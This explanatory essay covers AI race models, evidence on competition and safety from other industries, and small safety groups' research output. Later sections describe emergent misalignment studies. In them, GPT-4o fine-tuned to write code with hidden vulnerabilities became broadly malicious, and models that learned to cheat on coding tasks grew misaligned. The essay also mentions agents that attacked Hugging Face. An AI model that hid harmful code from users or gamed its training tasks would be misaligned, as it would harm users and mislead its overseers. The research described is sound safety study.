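Free help can lead the recipient to do less, which economists call crowding out. *On the private provision of public goods* (1986) analyses how far government spending on a public good reduces private contributions. In Varian's total-effort model, the reduction is one for one. If actor 1 wants a total effort of x̄₁ and actor 2 provides x₂, actor 1 provides x̄₁ − x₂.

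The developers with stakes of 10 in the earlier example wanted a total of 2.3 units of work. If a charity provides one unit, they cut their own work to 1.3 units, which saves them money but leaves the risk at 10%. The charity has to provide more than 2.3 units on its own before the risk starts to fall. If it provides 3 units, the developers do nothing and the risk is 5%.

This is a serious objection to some outside safety work, such as training techniques that make current products more reliable. A developer that was about to build the same thing can use the free version and spend its engineers' time on something else. But one-for-one crowding out requires the outside work to be a perfect substitute for the developer's own. Research that no company would have paid for doesn't replace any company's work, and neither does an independent check on a company's claims, because a company can't independently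 check itself. The actors in Varian's model are also more calculating than most people, judging by how little free-riding economists find in experiments.

Outsiders can avoid the problem by making safety work cheaper for the developers instead of doing it for them. If a free tool halved the cost of each unit of effort in the example, the developers would raise their total effort from 2.3 to 3 units, and the risk would fall from 10% to 5%. Their spending would still fall, from 2.3 to about 1.5. A small group that builds a good testing tool may therefore achieve more than one that uses the same money to test models itself. Under the weakest-link rule, outside help can do the opposite of crowding out. Helping the least careful actor do better gives the others a reason to do more, because their extra effort is no longer useless.

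Some people in the field extend the worry about crowding out to accident prevention. Accidents frighten companies and governments into spending more on safety, so preventing small ones may remove some of the pressure to prevent large ones. OpenAI did move resources to safety after its agents attacked Hugging Face. But nobody can be sure in advance that an accident will stay small. The argument is a better reason to fund policy work that makes use of accidents than to leave known faults unfixed.

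### When another developer adds little risk

The weakest-link example assumed that a single disaster is enough and is irreversible. If three developers each have an independent 10% chance of building a very powerful misaligned system, the overall risk depends heavily on what happens after one is built.

| What decides the outcome | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| One misaligned system is enough to cause it | 27% |
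| The first very powerful system prevents all later ones from mattering | 10% |
| One aligned system is enough to contain the others | 0.1% |

Extra developers increase the risk in the first case, make no difference in the second, and reduce it in the third, where building aligned systems has become a best-shot good. People who think attack is easier than defence expect something like the first case and want few developers. People who expect well-aligned AI to protect the world from poorly aligned AI expect something closer to the third. The 0.1% would be much higher if the developers tended to fail together.

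Even someone who expects the first or second case can argue that one more developer hardly matters because the outcome is already overdetermined, meaning that there are enough other causes to bring it about. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building a dangerously powerful system, each system has only a 10% chance of being aligned, and the first one built determines the outcome for everyone. One developer alone creates a 72% chance of disaster. A second raises it to 86%, and a third to 89%. The third adds only about three percentage points, although its own system would very probably be disastrous if it came first.

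The reply depends on a very pessimistic view of the existing developers. If one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe and each of n developers has an independent risk p of building one, the last to join adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the total risk. With ten developers at 50% each, the tenth adds about 0.1 percentage points, but at 1% each it adds about 0.9 points, nearly all of its own risk.

Pessimism about other developers also weakens the case for joining them. If nine developers each have a 50% risk, the total risk is 99.8%, and adding a tenth whose system is perfectly safe wouldn't reduce it. A safety-minded company that uses this pessimism to excuse its own risk can't also claim that its careful work will protect the world. It has to show that it makes the others safer, for instance by publishing methods that they adopt.

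All ten developers could also use the reply. Each would be right that leaving on its own would change almost nothing, yet the risk would disappear if they all left. The households in the dark lane have the same problem, and it is a reason to want an agreement or a law that applies to all the developers. The arithmetic is also based on the assumption that a new developer doesn't change the risk from the others. If the newcomer makes them hurry, it could raise all their risks.

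## Whether more developers make the race more dangerous

Researchers have written formal models of AI races since at least 2013. In most of them, extra developers increase the danger, but in some they reduce it. The results depend on assumptions about things nobody has measured, such as how much a few months' lead is worth.

### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of care, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI works safely. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

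Each team draws its capability at random between 0 and µ. When µ is large, capability mostly decides who wins, and a team gains little by cutting corners. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that reduces its care by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth e times its level of care, s. It also raises the chance of disaster by ε if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n equal teams. The expected gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams create a 50% risk, three create 67% and five create 80%. The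 risk rises because every team becomes less careful when another joins. If they all stayed as careful as before, an extra team would make no difference, since only one AI gets built.

The probability of disaster is higher still if the teams know each other's capabilities: 67% for two teams, 75% for three and 83% for five. The leader then takes just enough risk to stay ahead of the runner-up, and the runner-up is usually closer behind when there are more teams.

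An extra team can lower the risk if each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Only weak teams then cut corners, and although an extra team makes each of them more reckless, it also makes a weak winner less likely. With enmity at 0.5, the second effect is stronger once µ exceeds about 2.7, the point where the gap between the best and worst possible teams matters 2.7 times as much as abandoning all precautions. A third team reduces the risk from 4.7% to 3.1% at µ = 4, but raises it from 56% to 63% at µ = 1. In this example, a third team helps only where the risk with two is already below about 11%.

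Frontier developers know a good deal about each other, because they publish benchmark scores and anyone can try their products. This puts them closer to the case in which an extra team always raises the risk, although they know less about their rivals' unreleased models.

### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed and less into safety, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

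They also find that firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI only when there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, they still race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

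For example, suppose a firm values winning at 100 and a catastrophe at −400. Four rivals are already racing, with a 30% risk of catastrophe, so a firm that stays out expects to lose 120. If it joins, the risk rises to 32% and its expected loss from catastrophe to 128. But it also gains a one-in-five chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, which is worth 13.6, so its overall expected loss falls to 114.4. Every firm can reason this way, even though all of them would be better off if none raced.

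This gives executives a selfish reason to ask for regulation while spending billions on the race, because a rule that applied to everyone would let them slow down without losing. It also complicates proposals to limit computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety. A limit on chips could therefore make AGI less safe if the industry had already consolidated. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

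### What a month's delay is worth

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, presents a quantitative model of the race during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. If it goes slower, safety researchers have more time to learn before each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all of them.

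A laboratory will accept another month's delay only if that month removes enough danger. Gan calls the minimum amount the hurdle, and measures danger by adding up the monthly rates of catastrophe. A rate of 1% a month for a year adds up to 12%, which corresponds to an 11% chance of catastrophe. For competing laboratories the hurdle is:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

- N is the number of laboratories.
- r is the monthly discount rate, or how much value a payoff loses for each month of waiting. Gan sets it at 0.25%.
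- κ (kappa) measures how much a head start helps. Gan's value is 0.075, at which a month's lead improves a laboratory's odds against a given rival by nearly 8%, and a year's lead multiplies them by about 2.5.
- π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize. Gan sets it at one half for three laboratories, and they share the rest equally.

A laboratory that waits a month loses r because its payoff comes later. It also loses some of its chance at the prize to its N − 1 rivals, which lowers its expected payoff by κ(N − 1)π/N. Waiting makes its own models safer, but they account for only 1/N of the industry's danger. If a month's delay at every laboratory would remove an amount V of danger, a delay at one removes V/N. The laboratory therefore waits only if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N, which means V must reach a hurdle of Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

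A rule that delayed every laboratory equally would have a hurdle of only r, or 0.25% a month, because it would make the whole industry safer without changing any laboratory's odds of winning. For three racing laboratories, the hurdle is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. This is 33 times as high, mostly because the laboratories are competing for the prize.

### Two, three and four laboratories

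Gan calculates how fast the laboratories would go in each case, and what the risk would be.

| | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing laboratories | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing laboratories | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
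| Three under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% starting risk is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 18 months and the three laboratories, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that three racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose κ to fit. The model's real results are the changes from that starting risk. If the starting risk is 25% instead, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%.

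The results also depend on assuming that each laboratory always spends 5% of its computing power on safety, keeps the same computing power however many rivals it has, and never changes its research share. Danger is assumed to end with the takeoff period. The laboratories are also assumed to care only about their own losses, so the common rule in the table is the one that suits them best, and the public might want a stricter one.

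Gan's main version also holds total danger constant at any given speed, so four laboratories are no more dangerous than two unless they go faster. The rise from 53% to 81% comes entirely from laboratories going faster. In an alternative version, each laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger at a given speed, so adding a fourth raises total danger by a third if speed stays the same. The hurdle then peaks at 8.3% for three laboratories and falls to about 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five, so each goes a little slower. Total risk still rises with each extra laboratory, at least up to five, the most Gan tested.

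In the main version, a fifth laboratory adds no risk because four already spend everything they can on capability research. Merging two of today's five frontier developers would therefore not reduce the risk, which would fall substantially only when two developers were left. In the alternative version, every merger would reduce the risk.

The 69-month common rule is also an extreme comparison, since it almost stops capability research. If the rule could delay arrival by at most a year, the risk would be 47%, not much lower than the 53% for two unrestrained laboratories.

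### One laboratory's restraint, and audits

If only one of the three laboratories adopted the common rule's research share, the other two would reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction if all three followed the rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, because they expect competitors to slow down when a firm credibly commits to going slower. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a slight slowdown by slowing down if the prize is large and speeding up if it is small. At Gan's chosen values they do neither, which is discouraging for small unilateral steps such as Anthropic's 14-day waiting period.

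Gan also argues that audits alone won't slow the race. The White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and outside audits, sets no limit on speed, so each laboratory still gains as much as before from going faster. If audits led all three laboratories to raise safety's share of their computing power from 5% to 25%, the laboratories would also raise capability research's share from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. With the same share for safety under a common rule, the risk would fall to 4.1%.

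Audits reduce the risk by 21 percentage points in Gan's model, about as much as removing one of the three laboratories, and they don't require any laboratory to close or merge. Gan emphasises how much risk would remain, but audits would be well worth having if they increased safety spending fivefold. The model doesn't cover how well auditors detect problems, so it can't show whether audits would increase spending that much.

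### If laboratories published everything

In Gan's model, immediate publication would slow the laboratories as much as a common rule would. If every laboratory published each capability finding as soon as it made it, they would all work from the same frontier and arrive at the same time, so none could improve its chance of winning the prize by going faster. This removes the κ(N − 1)π part of the hurdle.

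The other part falls from Nr to r. When laboratories work separately, one that slows down bears all of its own delay but removes only one Nth of the danger. When they share a frontier, each laboratory's research affects everyone's arrival date and everyone's danger in the same proportion, so it makes exactly the trade-off between danger and delay that it would under a common rule. The risk would then be 6%, compared with 12% if speed no longer helped anyone win but the laboratories kept their findings private.

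Gan gives three ways real releases fall short of the ideal. Developers publish after a delay, which gives them a head start. They keep some research private, so they still have a reason to rush it. Foreign rivals, which the model of the race leaves out, can also read what they publish. Publishing only an AI model's weights falls even further short, because the weights reveal little about how it was trained.

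A laboratory would also have a strong reason to cheat by reading everyone else's findings and withholding its own. The model assumes that all laboratories spend the same share on safety, so it excludes the careless team that a 2015 Slate Star Codex post warned about. The result explains well why secrecy makes developers hurry, but is a weak argument for publishing frontier research today.

### Why two rivals could be worse than five

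Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) reached a nearly opposite conclusion about a year before the paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. In this model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make it more competitive, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The risk depends only on the developer with the loosest restrictions, so a developer with tighter ones would lose ground without making anyone safer. As a result, all developers end up with equally loose restrictions.

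In Polborn's model, a single developer takes no risk because it has nobody to beat. The risk is highest with two developers, and each additional rival makes all of them more careful, provided that the prize for winning is no larger than the loss from a catastrophe. With many rivals, slightly loosening one developer's restrictions is less likely to decide who wins, but a catastrophe would be just as bad. In one numerical example, the prize is a tenth as large as the loss from a catastrophe, and restrictions that are 10% looser improve a developer's odds against a rival by a third. The risk is then about 6.7% with two developers, 6.1% with three and a little under 5% with five. However, if a small advantage nearly always decides the race, developers drop all restraint.

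The result depends on the assumption that only the least cautious developer matters. If every developer could cause a catastrophe independently, a fifth developer would add its own risk to the total, which could easily outweigh a reduction of a percentage point or two. Restraint in this model also has no downside except reduced competitiveness, whereas the firms in the later paper have to divert resources from speed to safety.

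The disagreement matters most to people who want a few developers but not a monopoly. Among Gan's racing cases, going from three laboratories to two reduces risk the most, whereas Polborn finds that two is the worst number to stop at.

### When two firms slow down

The developers in all these models choose only once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can go. There is no danger while both firms stay within what safety research can handle. If either goes beyond it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

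When that risk is low enough, the firms always race. When it is high enough, pacing is stable and racing is not. Under pacing, firms that are tied pause at the limit of safety and then advance as that limit moves, while a firm that is behind hurries to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and pacing are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

The firms have a reason to keep pace with safety research, rather than race ahead of it, only if the extra danger from racing outweighs the extra profit. Suppose racing would make profits grow by 6% a year, and safety research moves half as fast as the firms could. Pacing then reduces growth to 3%, so it is worthwhile only if racing carries an effective risk of disaster of at least 3% a year. Firms that care only about profit would still race if the risk were 2% a year, which most other people would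 consider far too dangerous.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder because a firm that can keep improved models to itself for months can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, but their teams choose a level of care only once, so they can't use what they know to hold each other back. Real developers can respond to one another. OpenAI's complaint in November about not knowing its rivals' standards supports Fudenberg and Koh's recommendation of transparency about internal models. Fudenberg and Koh's results are for two firms, and five would presumably find it harder to match one another's pace.

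### Helping one developer pull ahead

A government could try to make the race safer by giving one developer a decisive lead. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. In the model, a large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster as unlikely as the government likes, because the others can no longer compete and the leader can concentrate on safety.

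A small subsidy for computing power can reduce safety. If safety becomes much harder to achieve as models improve, a developer that buys more computing power for both capability and safety may end up with a more capable but less safe model. For the same reason, making computing more expensive for everyone improves safety in some cases and reduces it in others.

Subsidising the more careful developer usually improves safety if that developer is much more careful than its rivals, but often reduces safety if it is only somewhat more careful. People who support a developer because it seems a little more responsible than the others may therefore be reducing safety.

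The finding about large subsidies also assumes that developers want better models only to beat their rivals. A leader that valued capability for its own sake might keep spending heavily on it after the others had given up.

### Races to the top

Competition can improve safety when safety helps a company win, as in Amodei's "Race to the Top" for job candidates. Customers can create the same pressure. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were capable and safe. When safety measures reduce performance little or not at all, evenly matched developers can remain safe, and it may be better to help a weaker developer catch up than to help the leader.

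*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies safety spending by competing firms that build products on one provider's language model. For instance, several travel agencies might use the model as a chatbot, and each would suffer if it gave customers bad legal advice. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. Competing firms therefore generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

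More intense competition can still reduce total spending on safety, because each firm earns lower profits and gains less from the investment. The model's provider may also spend too little, since its customers keep much of the benefit. A legal minimum would increase spending, but a very high one could drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy's model deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks, and the mechanism works much less well for them. A travel agency soon finds out when its chatbot gives bad advice, but nobody can reliably compare two frontier models by their chance of causing a catastrophe. If one did cause a catastrophe, the other developer's customers would suffer just as much. Job candidates may care more about these risks than customers do, which supports Amodei's version, but they also have to judge a company's practices from outside before they join.

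### Evidence from other industries

Nobody has been able to test these models properly on frontier developers, which are too few and too new for statistical comparisons. Evidence from older industries is mixed.

The United States stopped regulating air fares and routes in 1978, and many people feared that airlines would spend less on maintenance. Accident rates continued to fall. However, the economist Nancy Rose studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that less profitable ones tended to have more accidents, especially if they were small. Competition could therefore make flying less safe by reducing profits. The government kept its safety rules when it deregulated fares, which may be why this effect didn't show up in the overall accident rate.

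Evidence from American nuclear power is more encouraging. When states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies. Catherine Hausman, another economist, found that safety improved after the sales. The new owners depended on electricity sales for their income, so unplanned shutdowns were expensive, and they had a commercial reason to prevent many of the faults that also endanger the public.

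In the 1990s, English hospitals competed partly on price, and Carol Propper and her colleagues found that this competition shortened waiting times but increased deaths after heart attacks. Health authorities could easily see waiting times, but death rates weren't public. After reforms in 2006, hospitals competed for patients at fixed prices, and a later study by Propper and others found that this competition saved lives. Consolidation hasn't clearly improved hospital safety. A 2020 study of American hospital mergers, led by Nancy Beaulieu, found slightly worse patient experience at the acquired hospitals and no significant change in death rates.

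Frontier AI has more in common with the English hospitals of the 1990s, because buyers can see a model's abilities much more easily than its faults. But all these industries had safety regulators and could learn from frequent small failures, so none of them gives direct evidence about a race in which one failure could be irreversible.

Language models can also play racing games, although this reveals little about companies. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had each model play a company that could develop safely or move 50% faster but risk losing everything if it won. With three to five players, the number of competitors had no consistent effect, and the patterns varied between models. Some models could recite the rules but tracked the state of the game poorly. The paper describes its findings as exploratory.

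### Groups that only do safety work

In all the racing models, the competitors are organisations trying to build the most capable AI. A group that only does safety work isn't one of Gan's N laboratories, so adding such groups doesn't raise the hurdle.

The groups matter in these models because they can speed up safety research. Gan finds that if a month of safety work produced 25% more knowledge, the risk with three racing laboratories would fall from 75% to 66%. It would fall to 63% if the laboratories kept to their original speed, but they respond to the lower danger by going faster. This would cancel out about a quarter of the benefit, a much smaller loss than the one-for-one crowding out that some public-goods models predict. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes pacing stable in more circumstances and racing stable in fewer.

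This holds only while the groups stay out of the race. People who were worried about AI risk founded both OpenAI and Anthropic, and each company added another developer to the race.

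## What small teams have contributed to safety research

Small groups that do only safety work have now published enough to show whether they can speed up safety research.

### The publication record

Machine-learning researchers present much of their best work at three annual conferences: ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A 2026 survey used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that these conferences had accepted since 2019. Based on its title and abstract, the model assigned each paper to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, under AI safety.

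| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Some of this growth may be relabelling, because a classifier that reads only abstracts can't easily distinguish a new line of research from an old one that researchers now describe as safety work. Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers, followed by training methods for alignment, with 457.

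The survey also searched the papers' full texts for known safety organisations and funders. MATS, the mentoring programme, led 48 papers, the Canadian institute Mila led 46, and Google DeepMind led 42. The large developers contributed to more papers than they led. Google DeepMind had at least one staff member as an author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together, the three companies contributed to at most about a tenth of all the papers surveyed.

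In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to an organisation or funder on the list, compared with only 150 of the 954 papers with available text in 2026. Most of the growth has therefore come from people outside the organised safety field, many of them presumably at universities.

### Papers and citations

Companies look much more important if one counts citations instead of papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six leading American universities. Between January 2020 and March 2025, the universities published 795 papers on safety and reliability and the companies published 383. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the universities.

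In generative AI research as a whole, Google DeepMind was the only company with more citations than every university. But company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22, after Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. Some of the difference may reflect the fame of the companies' products. Citation counts also don't measure originality, and Strauss and colleagues point out that universities often establish the basic ideas that companies later refine.

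The comparison leaves out nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, so it is of little use for judging the smallest actors. It suggests, though, that outsiders study subjects that companies neglect. The universities published a little over twice as many generative AI papers as the companies, but more than six times as many on misinformation (53 against 8). Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have commercial reasons not to publicise the harm their products do. Even so, only 6% of the universities' papers dealt with misinformation, medicine, finance or the other high-risk areas the study examined, compared with 4% of the companies'.

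### What the counts miss

Counts of what the companies publish are also unreliable. For *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, Finke had a language model classify 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, which surprised Finke. A reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts on a separate site, which the analysis had not covered. Another reader objected that companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, so nobody can work out from public documents what share of their research is about safety.

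Counts can also miss whole topics. Redwood Research did much to start the study of AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is misaligned. Only nine of the 2,328 papers in the conference survey were on control. Much safety research appears as blog posts, reports, datasets or software, and small groups outside universities have less reason than academics to submit work to conferences.

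The greatest weakness of counting papers is that every paper gets equal weight. If safety research is partly a best-shot good, a few discoveries may matter more than hundreds of ordinary papers, so individual results are worth examining.

### Emergent misalignment

One of the best-known safety findings of 2025 came from a small team that was studying something else. Owain Evans, who leads research at the nonprofit Truthful AI, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that his team had been testing whether language models can describe their own behaviour. The researchers had fine-tuned GPT-4o (given it some extra training) to write code with hidden security holes. When they asked the model how aligned it was, it gave itself a low score. One of them, Jan Betley, then tried questions unrelated to code, and when asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, the model sometimes chose leading Nazis.

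Betley, Evans and six co-authors gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed vulnerability. The original model gave almost no misaligned answers in thousands of attempts. After the extra training, it gave them about 6% of the time on a set of questions chosen in advance, and about 20% of the time on eight questions selected because they showed the effect most clearly. The team called this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had produced many others.

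The researchers then changed the training data to find the cause. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans explains that the misalignment went away when the code was secure, and largely went away when users asked for insecure code, for instance for a security class. The cause therefore seems to be that the model learned to harm users without telling them. Evans suggests that a language model plays the part of an assistant, and that a generally malicious assistant is easier to learn than one who is malicious only about code.

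The team didn't need its own computing cluster, because OpenAI lets customers pay to fine-tune some of its models online. Evans guessed that all the experiments for an earlier paper, which also involved fine-tuning several models, had cost perhaps $50,000. However, the discovery depended on a service that OpenAI could have refused to offer, and probably also on having a strong model. Evans says weaker models, including open ones such as Qwen and Llama, showed much less misalignment after the same training, so a team that could use only those might easily have missed the effect.

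It seems unlikely that a large developer was about to make the same discovery. At least one developer, Anthropic, already had the main data needed for it, since the coding data came from one of its earlier studies. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that surveyed experts failed to predict the result.

Developers followed it up quickly. OpenAI published its own study in June 2025 and showed that training on bad medical, legal or car-repair advice had the same effect. Anthropic made the experiment more realistic by using its standard method for teaching Claude to write code, including some tasks on which the model could cheat. As the model learned to cheat, it also became misaligned in other ways. Evans also says that Anthropic found some unintended misalignment in internal models it had trained to answer even harmful requests.

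Others clearly use the finding, which is the weakest test of a contribution. There is also some evidence that it changed what developers do, since both companies had their own researchers study it. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) credits Betley and colleagues and says the company plans to use what it learned to audit models. Nobody can say how much this has lowered the chance of catastrophe, but developers now know of a way training can go wrong that almost no one had expected.

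### A result that needed a large laboratory

Betley and colleagues showed that GPT-4o had changed, but they couldn't look inside it to see how. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had that access because they worked at OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that separates a model's internal activity into many "features". Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone of voice.

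Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on a sample of GPT-4o's training text and obtained 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's activity before and after the harmful fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 whose activity had increased most. They then strengthened these features one at a time in the original model and weakened them in the misaligned ones, a technique called steering. Ten features had especially strong effects in both directions. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", made the original model misaligned when they strengthened it and reduced misalignment in the others when they weakened it.

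OpenAI also found that the damage was easy to repair. A model that had learned to write insecure code stopped giving misaligned answers in the tests after training on 120 examples of secure code. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported that the harmful training also weakens features associated with a helpful assistant. Strengthening one of these features brought misalignment below 1% in every affected model.

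No outside team could have done this research on GPT-4o, because OpenAI's customers can train the model but can't observe its internal activity and don't have the text it learned from. Only Anthropic could run its experiment, which used the company's own training process to test whether the problem might arise there. In both cases the small team found the phenomenon, and the large developers had what they needed to explain it and to check whether it affected their own products.

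### What open weights let outsiders study

Fourteen months after OpenAI, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) at the University of Bonn also found features that controlled misalignment, using four open-weight models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, they report that strengthening a single feature made an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Steering could also bring misaligned models back almost to normal.

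Vetter and colleagues then traced these features to their likely sources. They searched a million web documents from a collection of training text, and the best matches were often stories about villains and domination. Anyone can repeat this work because the models and the text are public. OpenAI's study reports examples from its training data, but outsiders have to trust its choice of examples.

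A researcher who has a model's weights can record its internal activity, steer the model, remove parts of it or retrain it without asking the developer. Other researchers can also download the same open-weight model years after a paper about it comes out. By contrast, when METR wanted to measure how AI had improved since 2019, OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so METR had to test the closest substitutes it could find.

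Open weights can't replace access to the newest closed models. Most developers who publish weights don't publish the training data, so Vetter and colleagues had to use a public collection instead. If a problem appears only in the most capable systems, researchers with open models will have to wait until those models catch up, which may take half a year or more.

### Methods that began in small groups

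OpenAI's explanation of emergent misalignment depended on sparse autoencoders, a method that small groups had helped to develop. The first paper that Wang and colleagues at OpenAI cite for the method is from 2023, by Hoagy Cunningham and four co-authors. Cunningham's team tested it on small open-weight language models and found that its features were easier to interpret than those from other methods. OpenAI's autoencoder, which has 2.1 million features, applies the same basic idea to a far larger model.

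However, Anthropic published similar results only a few weeks after Cunningham and colleagues, so the large developers would have had the method at almost the same time without the small team. The team's work was still useful, because two independent results are more convincing than one and the team used models that anyone could download. But emergent misalignment is a much stronger example of research that only happened because a small group existed.

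Activation oracles are a newer example. Adam Karvonen led this project in 2025, with Evans among his collaborators. An activation oracle is a language model trained to read another model's internal activity, or its own, and describe it in ordinary sentences, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces a long list of features that people then have to interpret. The researchers trained the oracle on many examples where they knew the right answer, then tested it on different tasks. In one, a model played a version of Taboo in which it had to avoid saying a secret word, and the oracle had some success at recovering the word from the model's internal activity.

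Evans calls the original results mixed. An oracle always answers fluently, even when it is wrong, and a user may not be able to tell. He also doubts that oracles could find a backdoor, a hidden phrase that switches a model to different behaviour, while the phrase is absent. Since then, Anthropic has worked on the method internally, and other researchers have made open versions that invent fewer things. Evans expects oracles to improve with more training data and more capable models. If he is right, the method will increasingly favour groups with more computing power, even though a small group developed it.

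### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known contribution is a way to measure how capable AI systems are by the length of the tasks they can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a task's length as the time it takes a skilled person. Most benchmarks instead give a percentage score, which is hard to relate to real work and stops being useful once models get nearly everything right.

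The 26 authors, most of them at METR, assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software. The shortest took a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. Experienced professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR then had AI models try each task about eight times and fitted this curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

- p is the model's chance of completing a task.
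- t is the time the task takes a person.
- h is the model's time horizon.
- β (beta) measures how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.
- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability.

When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%. A model's time horizon is therefore the length of task that it completes half the time. For OpenAI's o3, this was about 110 minutes. METR found that models' horizons were four to six times shorter at an 80% success rate. If o3's was five times shorter, o3 would complete 80% of tasks that take a person 22 minutes and, because the curve is symmetrical, 20% of those that take about nine hours.

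GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Between then and early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. If the trend continued, models would be able to do a month's work sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

Kwa and colleagues also cautioned that models did worse on messy tasks, where instructions were less clear or feedback was poor, although they were improving at these just as quickly. The time a task takes also depends heavily on the person. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own programmers to fix problems in METR's code, because they didn't know the code. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a capable newcomer two hours, and someone who has worked on the project for years would need less time.

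This research needed mostly human labour. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, the timed attempts would have cost about $250,000, which is a large sum for a small nonprofit but trivial for a frontier developer. People would probably have trusted METR's chart less if it had come from a company selling the models. Developers also use METR's evaluations. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before release.

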